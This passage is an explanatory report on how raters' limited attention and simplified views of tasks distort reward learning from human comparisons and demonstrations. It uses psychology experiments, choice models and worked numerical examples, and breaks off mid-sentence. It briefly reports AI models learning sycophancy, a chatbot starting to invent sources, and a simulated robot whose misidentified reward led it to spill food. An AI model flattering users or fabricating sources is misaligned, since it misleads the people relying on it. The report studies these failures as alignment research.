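# How feedback givers' simplified mental models of tasks distort reward learning

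## How AI systems learn a reward from people, and where a simplified view enters

Reward learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on human judgment. Developers collect comparisons, ratings or demonstrations from people, infer from them a numerical measure of how good outcomes are (the reward), and train the system to score highly on it. This spares them from writing a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate driver, which nobody knows how to do. But anything people don't consider when they give feedback can be missing from the reward.

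Suppose a rater has to compare two chatbot answers to a question about mixing two medicines. One is fluent and confident but wrong on an important point, and the other is correct but clumsy. Checking the facts would take fifteen minutes and there are many more pairs to compare, so the rater picks the fluent one. Other raters do the same with other questions. The developers then fit a reward model, a function trained to score answers in place of the human, to all these choices. The function that fits best gives high scores for fluency and little credit for accuracy. A chatbot trained on those scores becomes more fluent but no more accurate, although no rater wanted wrong answers. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that people who evaluate answers have limited time and attention, so they look at what is quick to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence,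 and can miss what takes careful thought.

### Learning from comparisons

The medicine example follows the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems. A language model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater marks the best one. Developers fit a reward model to many of these judgments. They then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that the reward model scores its answers higher. They often repeat the process with new answers from the updated model.

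Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the resulting data contain little information. Raters may express a preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers have typically reduced this to a binary signal before fitting the reward model. The "chosen" label means only that the rater preferred that answer to the alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong.

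To turn choices into numbers, developers normally use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a rater chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The log odds of choosing A equal A's reward minus the other answer's reward. If the careful answer has a reward of 3 and the fluent one a reward of 1, the difference is 2, and the formula predicts that raters choose the careful answer 88 percent of the time. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation. If 73 percent of raters choose the fluent answer, the log odds in its favour are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so its fitted reward is about one point higher than the careful answer's. If raters split evenly, the two fitted rewards are equal.

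The formula allows for mistakes, and for more of them when two answers are close in value. But it assumes that each answer has a single numerical value, and that the odds of a rater choosing one answer over another depend only on those two values. Treating the fitted number as an answer's real worth also assumes that raters took account of everything relevant to that worth. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant of RLHF without a separate reward model, assumes the same relationship between choices and rewards.

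### Learning from demonstrations

Robots often learn from people who perform the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works back from what the demonstrator did to a reward that would make the behaviour sensible. To do this the learner needs some account of how people choose, and the standard one is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that it covers demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even the act of switching a robot off. A person picks option c from a set of options C with probability

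$$P(c \mid r, C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks options with high reward. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. If three routes have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the person takes the best one about 71 percent of the time with β = 1 and about 95 percent of the time with β = 3. With only two options and β = 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

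The learner then applies Bayes' rule. For each candidate reward, it calculates how probable the observed demonstration would have been and multiplies the result by how plausible that reward seemed beforehand. In a long task, it does the calculation step by step, using the long-run value of each action. The formulas are still used. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the noisy-rational model for demonstrations and Bradley-Terry for preferences.

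Demonstrations require stronger assumptions than comparisons do. A rater sees both options, but a demonstrator chooses from a set that nobody has written down. The learner usually assumes this set is every path the person could have taken, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can worsen the inferred reward. The learner also assumes that the demonstrator knows how the task works. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), standard IRL implicitly assumes that all demonstrations reflect the same pattern of attention across features (properties of an outcome that could affect its value). *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) presents a method that gives each feature its own β, but the method assumes equal attention to all features unless the robot tells the person where to look.

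### Where people simplify

Judging whether a learned reward is distorted requires something to compare it with. Xing uses the term "deliberative reward" for the evaluation that whoever commissions the feedback wants a person to apply after considering all the relevant information under the intended criterion. Nobody can observe this reward directly, because no rater considers everything, so empirical studies need a stand-in, such as a fact-checked answer key, the same person's verdict after more time, or, in a simulation, a reward that the experimenter wrote. Because the deliberative reward depends on the criterion, a rater who ignores accuracy has left out nothing relevant if the instructions ask only for the more pleasant reply.

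People can fall short of this standard at different points, and each point matches a different part of the noisy-rational formula.

**Overlooking a feature of the outcome** changes r, the value that the person sees. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and fluency a weight of 1, the careful answer is again worth 3 and the fluent one 1. A rater who overlooks accuracy sees the careful answer as worth 0 and the fluent one as worth 1, and chooses the fluent answer 73 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to many such choices will learn a weight of 1 for fluency and 0 for accuracy. It will also predict these raters' choices as well as any model could, so testing it on new labels from the same people won't reveal the error.

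Planning with a wrong or simplified picture of a task changes what a person expects an option to lead to. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who does not know about bike lanes and stands in one. An observer who assumes the pedestrian does know about them may conclude that this person wants to be hit by a bicycle. In a less extreme example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food franchise, but she can reach the bakery's courtyard only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked. She goes to the franchise, and a standard learner infers that she likes it better. The paper's analysis draws on value-guided construal, a psychological account of how people weigh the usefulness of a mental picture against the effort of holding it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*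 (2025) also uses this account to infer what a decision-maker attended to.

**Considering too few options** changes C, the set in the denominator. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing a cheaper, fuller packet in the same shop. A learner that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

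Freedman and colleagues also simulated a demonstrator on a grid containing lava who considered only paths that end at the goal square, since to people "goal" can mean "end". One path avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. The demonstrator never considered it and gave a long demonstration that ran into lava. The learner treated the lava-free path as one the demonstrator had considered and rejected, and so inferred a badly wrong reward. In the worst case they describe, the person's choice is the worst possible feedback for the true reward among the options in the learner's model, so the learner's estimate moves towards the opposite of that reward. Across randomly generated option sets, however, the median loss in performance was zero for every type of mismatch, because the error was often too small to change the learner's best course of action. These were toy worlds with two features,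 and the option sets did not come from observing people.

The categories overlap. For example, Alice's false belief about the city removes the bakery from her options. Distinguishing the categories still helps identify the source of an error. A rater comparing two answers side by side may have overlooked a feature of either one, but a missing option can't explain the choice between them because both are in view.

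### Other sources of error

If one rater in five clicks at random, the share preferring the careful answer falls from the 88 percent seen among attentive raters to about 80 percent, and the fitted gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4. The careful answer still ranks higher, and more labels make that order clearer. But when most raters ignore the facts, the order can reverse, and more labels then only make the wrong estimate more precise.

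Near-even votes are harder to interpret because they can arise in two ways. The answers may be close in value, or the important difference between them may be hidden. Xing draws this distinction in a model of comparisons under limited attention. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in reward. Hidden differences are the greater worry for safety, since a subtly harmful answer may look as good as a sound one.

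Raters who value different things can produce the same pattern of choices as raters who overlook something. Two raters may both check every fact and still disagree because one wants a brief reply and the other a thorough one, and more time would not change that. A record of choices alone does not show whether a disagreement comes from values or oversight, so a researcher has to find out whether it persists after both raters have considered everything relevant.

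A reward model can also learn shortcuts even when the labels are sound. If the careful answers in a dataset happen to be longer, the fitted function may reward length even though no rater cared about it. Lambert lists biases that can pass from preference data into a finished model, including wordiness, formatting habits, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the preference disproportionately. Lambert traces sycophancy to the people who give the feedback. Finding one of these habits in a trained model does not by itself show whether it came from the raters or the fitting procedure.

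### Human judgment in training in 2026

AI systems now produce much of the feedback that people once gave, and the publisher Manning describes synthetic data as increasingly replacing human annotation. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Developers can often check answers automatically in mathematics and in tasks with exact formatting rules. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies pairwise preferences and rubrics (lists of grading criteria) as the two dominant forms of supervision where automatic checking isn't possible.

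Companies' own documents confirm that people still do several of these jobs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that workers hired through data platforms help improve the company's models by selecting preferences, evaluating safety and running adversarial tests. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work. It also lists synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models and, subject to privacy settings, people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT.

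The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that one data company, Mercor, has 30,000 contractors and pays them a total of more than 4 million US dollars a day. 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes one of these workers under the pseudonym Katya. She joined several hundred people who invented user questions, wrote ideal answers and then listed in detail what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, so haste is only part of the problem. A rubric writer with plenty of time still decides which criteria to list, and a grader who follows the list will not score anything missing from it.

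People also set the standard for automated judges. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared long research reports in pairs, with at least three experts voting on each pair and the majority deciding. Their votes were used for both training and evaluation. If experts in such a project miss an error deep in a report, the automated judge can learn to miss it too, and checking the judge against the same votes will not reveal the problem.

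### What each kind of evidence can answer

Studies of this problem look at different stretches of the path from a person's simplified view to the behaviour of a trained system.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology experiments | Which details do people drop when they plan or judge? | Whether paid raters drop the same ones at work |
| Mathematical results | If people overlook things in a stated way, what reward will a learner recover, and would more data help? | Whether real people fit the stated assumptions |
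| Simulations | How much harm does a known bias do when the experimenter knows the true reward? | Whether the programmed bias resembles a human one |
| Studies of real demonstrators and raters | How does feedback change with time, information or the design of the task? | How far the effect carries over to commercial training |
| Records of annotators at work | What do raters read, and how long do they spend on it? | Whether closer reading would have changed their verdicts |
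| Audits of data, reward models and deployed systems | Which features do existing labels and scores favour? | Whether raters, the choice of examples or the fitting caused it |
| Tests of remedies | Does a new procedure bring feedback or the learned reward closer to a better-informed standard? | Whether the gain holds for other tasks and other people |

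## Laboratory evidence that people simplify tasks

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people usually "satisfice", meaning that they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. He thought they rarely search for the best option because comparing every possibility takes more time and knowledge than they have. Someone who wants a flat below a certain rent and within half an hour of work stops at the first one that qualifies, although the next listing might be better. An observer who assumes that this person compared every available flat will draw false conclusions about their tastes.

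Psychologists have since described many other heuristics, decision rules that ignore part of the available information. Three of them fit the comparisons raters make. Suppose two answers to a medical question each have scores from 0 to 5 on three features, and each feature has a weight for how much it matters under the intended criterion.

| Feature | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
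| Accuracy | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety warnings | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Clarity | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | | 37 | 31 |

A full weighted sum multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Answer A gets the higher total, mainly because answer B leaves out most of the warnings.

A person who uses take-the-best compares the options one feature at a time, starting with the most important, and stops at the first feature on which they differ. (In most experiments, "most important" means the feature that most reliably points to the better option.) Here the first difference is in accuracy, where Answer B scores 5 against 4, so the person chooses B without considering the warnings and would do the same if the gap were larger.

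Tallying means counting the features on which each option is better, ignoring the features' weights and the size of the differences. By this count, Answer B wins two features to one.

In elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, a person picks a feature at random, with a higher chance for more important ones, and drops any option that falls below a minimum on it. They repeat this until one option remains. If the minimum is 4 on every feature, both answers pass on accuracy, B fails on warnings and A fails on clarity. Warnings have a weight of 3 and clarity a weight of 2, so the person chooses A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent.

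If every rater used take-the-best, reward learning could get information about warnings only from choices between answers that tied on accuracy.

### How well simple rules predict people's choices

Recent experiments suggest that people use more of the information than these rules allow, at least when it is shown to them. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that proposes theories of choice, designs experiments to tell them apart and recruits participants online. The participants chose between two products based on ratings from several experts whose reliability they knew.

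Across ten experiments with numerical ratings, take-the-best and tallying mispredicted the share of people choosing each option by roughly 36 and 38 percentage points, respectively. The theory the system settled on was off by about 13 points. It is a weighted sum with diminishing returns, in which the step from 0 to 1 on a rating counts for more than the step from 4 to 5. In a preregistered follow-up, people chose the option with the advantage at the low end of the scale 58 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if equal steps counted equally. A second test of the same idea found a much smaller effect, of about three percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

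A theory closer to Simon's, in which people turn each rating into a pass or a fail and then add up the passes, weighted by reliability, did equally well on average error. Jagadish and colleagues preferred the diminishing-returns theory because more than half of the pass-or-fail theory's predictions were close to an even split, which makes large errors unlikely but explains little.

When the ratings were yes or no, the best-performing theory included the heuristics as special cases. It raises each expert's reliability to a power that differs from person to person. A power near zero makes the experts count equally, as in tallying. A power of one gives an ordinary weighted sum, and a high power makes the most reliable expert dominate, as in take-the-best. The theory also predicted choices in an older study better than any of the three strategies did.

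Mixed strategies are plausible too. A follow-up, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), ran the same search on an AI model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, then checked the resulting theories against the ten human experiments. In the best theory, people consult the most reliable expert first and sometimes stop there if the difference is large, but otherwise weigh everything. Its predictions were off by about 14 percentage points.

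So we can't assume that raters generally base their decisions on a single reason. But these tasks had at most five ratings per product, and reading one more number took almost no time. The rater in the report's opening example, who was comparing two answers about mixing medicines, would have needed fifteen minutes to check the facts.

### Choosing which details to think about

Heuristics describe how people use information that is already in view. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied an earlier step, in which a person settles on which parts of a task to think about at all. They call their account value-guided construal. A construal c is a set of details, and its value is

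$$\text{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

Here VOR stands for "value of representation". π_c is the plan that would be best if only the details in c existed, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real task, and |c| is the number of details, each of which takes one unit of mental effort. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves the couch out of a plan to pull a coffee table across the living room. The plan seems fine, but the person backs into the couch.

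Suppose a perfectly planned route is worth 10 and there are three obstacles in the area. Ignoring the first lowers that value by 4, ignoring the second lowers it by 0.5, and ignoring the third doesn't change it, and these losses add together if the person ignores more than one.

| Obstacles the person thinks about | Value of the plan in reality | Mental cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
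| First | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| First and second | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All three | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The best construal contains only the first obstacle. The person does slightly worse than they could have, but doing better would have taken more effort than it was worth. When losses add like this, a detail is worth including only if ignoring it causes a loss of more than one unit. Real obstacles can interact, for example when two together close a gap, and then no such simple test works.

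Ho and colleagues tested the account in a series of preregistered maze experiments. Participants moved a dot to a goal through an 11-by-11 grid with a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven blue obstacles, which changed on every trial. The whole maze was visible, so any obstacle they overlooked was in plain view. In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes. After each maze, they rated their awareness of every obstacle on an eight-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's probability that an obstacle was in the construal.

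To check whether people simply notice whatever lies along their route, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles affected the best route but lay far from it. Seventy-eight people planned with the obstacles in view, moved after the obstacles had disappeared, and then picked which of two locations had contained one. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence, even after the researchers accounted for what two other groups remembered. One group had looked at the same patterns without planning a route, and the other had followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path.

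Memory is an indirect measure of what someone was thinking about, so another version of the experiment hid the obstacles until the participant moved the mouse over them. Participants more often uncovered the obstacles that the model marked as valuable, and looked at them for longer. Across nine measures from 825 participants, a more flexible version of the model explained between 30 and 87 percent of the variation between obstacles. Those figures are for averages over many people, with the model adjusted to each measure, and the model may describe any one person less well.

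### What people notice besides what matters

Ho and colleagues left open how people find a good construal. Working out whether an obstacle matters seems to require planning with it first, which would use up the effort that simplifying was supposed to save.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to value-guided construal, in which people start with an almost empty picture and imagine moving through it. They add an obstacle only when the imagined path is about to hit it, and may later forget it. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and found that their model matched people's mouse movements better than value-guided construal did. Its correlations in two experiments were 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74. The two models performed almost equally well on memory.

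A new experiment distinguished more sharply between value-guided construal and the just-in-time model. Participants predicted which of five bins a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles deflected the ball without changing the bin. Others strongly affected the result, but the ball hit them in only about half of the simulated falls. Participants remembered the obstacles that didn't change the bin better, whereas value-guided construal implies that they should remember the others better. The correlation between predicted and actual memory was -0.65 for value-guided construal and 0.84 for the just-in-time model.

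This disagreement matters to anyone collecting feedback. If people choose details by their value, raising the stakes should make raters attend to the important ones. But if people pick up details as they come across them, even a very important detail can fail to come to mind. For example, a rater who is following what an answer says seems likely to overlook a missing safety warning, because there is nothing in the text to notice.

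A detail's position also affects whether people are aware of it. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira et al., 2025) reanalysed two of the maze datasets and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. Participants who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours, even irrelevant ones. They came closer to the ideal construal when the important obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. Some participants also favoured the same side from maze to maze, whether or not the important obstacles were there.

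These departures from the ideal did little visible harm. Participants solved 95 percent of the mazes in under 20 seconds, and they were faster on trials where their awareness differed more from the model's predictions. The task was easy enough that a poor construal could still produce a good route. Some rating tasks may be this easy too, but a rater's correct answer doesn't show whether the reason behind it was shallow.

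### Habits that outlast their usefulness

People can also keep using a simplification after it stops being sensible. Psychologists have known a version of this since the 1940s, when Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks and asked them to fix the lit candle to a wall. Many failed because they saw the box only as a container and didn't think to use it as a shelf.

*Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) attributes such failures to the effort of switching from one way of seeing a task to another, in addition to the effort of thinking about details. Two preregistered online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, tested this idea by having participants navigate mazes around blocks that had notches in them. According to Ho's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the notches were of little use in the early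 mazes, and people sensibly ignored them. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts, but people often kept treating the blocks as solid.

To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut saves 2 units and thinking about notches uses 1. A newcomer would gain 1 unit by noticing the notches. Someone who has learned to ignore them would use another 1.5 units to switch, and so would lose 0.5 on the next maze. Over two mazes, switching would bring a net gain of 0.5, but only a person who suspects that the notches have become useful has a reason to switch.

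Annotation work could have the same problem. A rater who has checked the citations in fifty answers and found no errors has good reason to stop checking. If the next version of the chatbot starts inventing sources, the rater may be slow to notice. The maze studies make this plausible, but their participants took part in short online sessions and didn't rate any text.

### When simplifying is efficient

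Simplifying a task can be rational. Prystawski (2020) defines resource rationality as the principle that people make optimal use of their limited time and cognitive resources. On this view, we should compare a person's decision with the best one they could have made given the time and effort that thinking takes. By this standard, someone who ignores the second obstacle in the example above is acting sensibly. The economic theory of rational inattention starts from a similar trade-off.

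*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) provides good evidence for this position. It calculates the best planning strategy for several environments, taking into account both the quality of the plan and the effort of making it. People's strategies changed between environments much as the optimal strategies did. The optimal model explained their behaviour better than flexible combinations of known heuristics in seven of eight environments, though people still deviated from it systematically.

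Felso, in a dissertation on individual differences in planning, argues that a plan that looks poor may be optimal for someone who finds looking ahead especially taxing. This may be right, but the usual objection is that researchers who decide how much effort thinking takes after seeing the behaviour can make many mistakes look efficient. Predictions made in advance, like those of Ho and colleagues, are a better test. The falling-ball experiment is also a useful check, because participants remembered obstacles that made no difference to the answer.

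Even if people simplify tasks efficiently, they do so for their own benefit. In the mazes, participants who ignored an obstacle ran into it themselves, and hesitating over a new route could cost them a ten-cent bonus. A rater also spends the effort, but most of the harm from a wrong label falls on people who later use the trained system.

A simplification that is efficient for the rater can still leave everyone else worse off, as a small change to the earlier example shows. Suppose ignoring a feature harms users by 4 units, checking it takes 1 unit of effort from the rater, and the rater feels only a tenth of the users' loss. The rater compares 0.4 with 1 and skips the check, even though it would prevent 4 units of harm for 1 unit of effort. Because a label can influence how a system answers thousands of people, even the feature whose neglect harms users by 0.5 units per conversation may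 be worth checking.

How often this happens depends on how much raters care about users they will never meet, and on whether their employer rewards careful work. The maze and product experiments don't show how often it happens, because nobody in them was judging on someone else's behalf. They also don't support the idea that raters are lazy, since on the resource-rational account, a conscientious person with a quota would skip many of the same checks.

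### From mazes to long texts

According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, earlier work on value-guided construal used simple settings, such as mazes, for experimental control. Chen and colleagues list some simplifications in their own tasks: nothing in the display moves, there is only one object to follow, and only a few of the other objects matter.

Judging a long answer involves difficulties that these tasks leave out. Participants can see a maze obstacle at a glance, but a rater has to read as far as the ninth paragraph to catch a false claim there. The rater also has to know that the claim is false, whereas a participant who is aware of a wall already knows that it blocks the way. A rater can read a wrong dosage attentively and remember it afterwards without realizing it is wrong, so high awareness in the psychologists' sense would not guarantee a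 good label.

A rater who misses an error may also never find out, whereas people solving a maze discover a forgotten wall as soon as they hit it. Reasonable people may disagree about which features of a long report matter, while everyone can agree on a maze's shortest route.

The numbers from these experiments shouldn't be applied to annotation work. Considering an extra obstacle on a screen doesn't take the same effort as checking an extra source, and the share of details that people ignore in a seven-obstacle maze doesn't predict the share they ignore in a ten-page report. The experiments do suggest behaviors to look for when people rate real text, such as missing errors outside the main argument or continuing to skip a check after it has become useful. Testing for either requires texts with known errors and some record of what the raters read.

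## Mathematical results on comparisons by raters who overlook features

Suppose correctness is worth 3 points and polish is worth 1. A rater compares a correct but plain answer with a wrong but polished one, and gives correctness only a fifth of the attention it deserves. The rater then values correctness at 0.6 points but still values polish, which takes no effort to notice, at 1. The correct answer seems worse by 0.4 points, and under the Bradley-Terry model the rater chooses it about 40 percent of the time. A fully attentive rater would choose it 88 percent of the time.

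More labels don't help. A reward model fitted to many of this rater's choices will settle on weights of 0.6 and 1.

Now consider a rater who sometimes checks properly. In one comparison out of five, this person verifies the facts and chooses as a fully attentive rater would. In the other four, they judge on polish alone and choose the correct answer 27 percent of the time. The overall share is

$$0.2\times 0.88+0.8\times 0.27\approx 0.39$$

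This rater would have to check the facts in more than 38 percent of comparisons for the correct answer to win a majority. If the rater checked only every third pair, the developers would still receive data that favour the wrong answer.

Both raters give correctness some weight. When two answers are equally polished, the rater who skims chooses the correct one 65 percent of the time, and the occasional checker does so 59 percent of the time. The fitted reward therefore also gives correctness some weight, but too little when the correct answer is the less polished one.

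### Blind spots in the rater and in the reward model

A reward model can also go wrong when the raters are attentive but its inputs leave out something they considered. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally polished answers, one correct and one wrong, and pick the correct one 95 percent of the time. The reward model's inputs show whether an answer cites sources but not whether it is correct. The raters don't care about citations, but only one answer in each pair has them, and in 90 percent of pairs it is the correct one. The answer with citations therefore wins about 86 percent of the time, and the fitted reward gives citations 1.8 points because they are correlated with correctness.

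In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this kind of leak with a simulated robot that spoon-feeds a person. They generated the preferences from a known reward, so no human raters were involved. When the reward model's inputs included everything the preferences depended on, the trained robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the information about the food, it succeeded 4 percent of the time. The reward model had put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and some weight on arm movements that had no bearing on the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The task was still possible without the missing information, since a robot trained directly on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time.

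For language models, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that strong correlations between response features can make a reward model fail on new kinds of examples. It recommends that developers deliberately vary the features instead of using whatever response pairs are available.

That advice works when attentive raters have judged correctness. Their choices then contain information about correctness, which developers can recover with better inputs or a better mix of examples. If the raters didn't check the facts, their choices contain little of that information, and improving the reward model won't recover it.

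### Skipping a check as an economic choice

Xing analyses the inattentive rater with the help of rational inattention, an economic theory that builds on work by Christopher Sims. In this theory, people don't know exactly what each option is worth, and they decide how much to find out. A rater picks a way of examining the answers that maximises

$$\text{expected value of the choice}-\kappa\times\text{information acquired}$$

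Here κ is the time or effort needed to acquire one unit of information. The information acquired is the mutual information between the evidence and the choice. It is zero if the rater would make the same choice regardless of the evidence, and it grows as the choice depends more strongly on the evidence.

The solution has a simple form, which the economists Matějka and McKay published in 2015. Provided the rater sometimes chooses each answer, the log odds of choosing answer A over answer B are

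$$\alpha+\frac{\Delta}{\kappa}$$

where Δ is how much better A really is, and α is the log odds with which the rater picks A across all the cases they think they might be facing. Suppose the plain answer is better by 2 points and the rater has no leaning either way. At a price of 1, the rater chooses it 88 percent of the time, and at a price of 5, 60 percent of the time. If the rater also picks the plain answer in only 30 percent of comparisons that look like this one, α is about −0.85, and at a price of 5 the share drops to 39 percent.

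When getting information takes enough effort, a rater does best not to look at all. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, point out that people in rational inattention models may never choose some options, which most standard choice models rule out. For example, suppose the plain answer is better by 2 points in a fifth of the pairs, and the polished one is better by 1 point in the rest. If each unit of information takes effort worth more than 2.25 points, the rater will pick the polished answer every time, and the labels will contain no information about which plain answers were better.

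Xing then takes a looser version of the formula as a model of real labels:

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ over }B)}{P(B\text{ over }A)}=\eta+\beta\,\bigl(R(A)-R(B)\bigr)$$

R is the deliberative reward, and the multiplier β ≥ 0 represents attention. The default η covers anything that pushes the rater towards one answer regardless of its worth, such as its position on the screen, its format or how striking it is. Both β and η can vary between comparisons, whereas the Bradley-Terry model has no default and keeps β constant.

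Economists call this kind of equation a reduced form because it describes behaviour without deriving it from the person's aims. Xing says that the theory of inattention motivates the model but does not fully establish it. The theory derives the default from both the rater's expectations and how hard information is to get, whereas the model lets the default take any value. The model can therefore cover order and format effects that the theory doesn't explain, but it rules out very little. Nobody has shown that attention in real annotation work multiplies reward differences in this way.

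The model exactly fits the skimming rater from the opening example, with attention of 0.2 and a default bonus of 0.8 for polish. Comparing the correct answer with the polished one gives 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 = −0.4, as before. So the model can represent attention to one feature and not another, but only by counting the extra influence of polish as a default bonus.

### Hard because close, hard because hidden

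If 52 or 53 percent of raters prefer one answer, the log odds are about 0.1. Under the formula, this fits both a 0.1-point difference that raters give full attention and a 2-point difference that they give one-twentieth of full attention.

Because of this ambiguity, developers who collect extra labels on near-even pairs may be choosing the pairs that raters can't judge. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, these pairs are worth the extra labels because a label gives the most information about the difference in reward when the vote is close to even. Xing shows that under limited attention this information is multiplied by β². With no attention and no default, each label is as unpredictable as a coin toss and contains no information about the reward.

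Some even splits would remain if raters paid full attention. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who judges by several priorities at once, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. This person may consider everything and still have no settled answer about whether a runaway trolley should spare a thousand strangers or their own mother. If the form requires a choice, they may respond arbitrarily. It isn't clear that such a person has a single deliberative reward for the labels to measure.

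### Fitted rewards have to add up

If a reward model puts answer A 2 points above answer B, and B 1 point above answer C, it must put A 3 points above C. The raters' log odds don't have to add up this way. Xing proves that a single set of rewards can reproduce the log odds exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A.

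Raters who pay equal attention to every comparison and have no defaults pass this test. If β is 0.2 everywhere, all the differences in reward shrink to a fifth of their size, so the labels look noisier than those from attentive raters, but the ranking stays the same.

The rater who skims also passes the test. This rater's default acts as a fixed bonus for each answer, so the differences in bonus between answers cancel around a loop of comparisons, just as differences in a real reward would. The weights of 0.6 and 1 therefore fit all of this rater's comparisons perfectly.

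The log odds for a rater who checks one pair in five do not add up across comparisons. If the developers also show this rater a wrong, plain answer, the log odds are 0.37 for the correct plain answer over the wrong plain one, and −1 for the wrong plain answer over the wrong polished one. These sum to −0.63, but the log odds are −0.44 when the rater compares the correct plain answer directly with the wrong polished one. A reward model can only fit a compromise between the two figures.

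Xing shows with a three-item example that such compromises can reverse a ranking even when most raters get every comparison right. For illustration, the items could be answers A, B and C, with deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Answer A is long and technical, so comparing it with either of the others takes effort, while B and C are short and easy to compare with each other. There are no defaults.

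| Comparison | Difference in reward | Attention | Log odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B over C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 62% |

A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, which is the correct order. Suppose the developers collect equally many labels on each pair. Fix C's reward at 0, and call the fitted rewards of the other two answers a and b. When log odds are small, the best fit makes each answer's total lead over its rivals match the observed total:

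$$(a-b)+a=0.1+0.1,\qquad (b-a)+b=-0.1+0.5$$

The solution is a ≈ 0.27 and b ≈ 0.33. In general, if the three log odds are ε, ε and 5ε, the fitted rewards are 8/3 ε for A and 10/3 ε for B. The reward model ranks B first because B beats C by a wide margin, and that margin is wide because the comparison was easy.

The error would be hard to notice. The fitted rewards imply that 48 percent of raters prefer A to B, when the true figure is 52.5 percent, and the other two predictions are also off by about four points. Detecting a gap of that size takes several hundred labels on the same pair, so a dataset with one label per pair could not reveal it. The ranking also depends on how often the developers sample each pair. If they compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted rewards would be in the right order.

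Inconsistent loops of comparisons may be a sign of uneven attention. Xing finds a small excess of them in public votes on chatbots, but pooling people with different tastes can also produce them.

### What comparisons alone leave open

Even with unlimited labels on a pair, developers learn only one number, the log odds, which depends on the default, the attention and the difference in reward. If 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the log odds are about 0.4, and all of the following explanations are consistent with that number.

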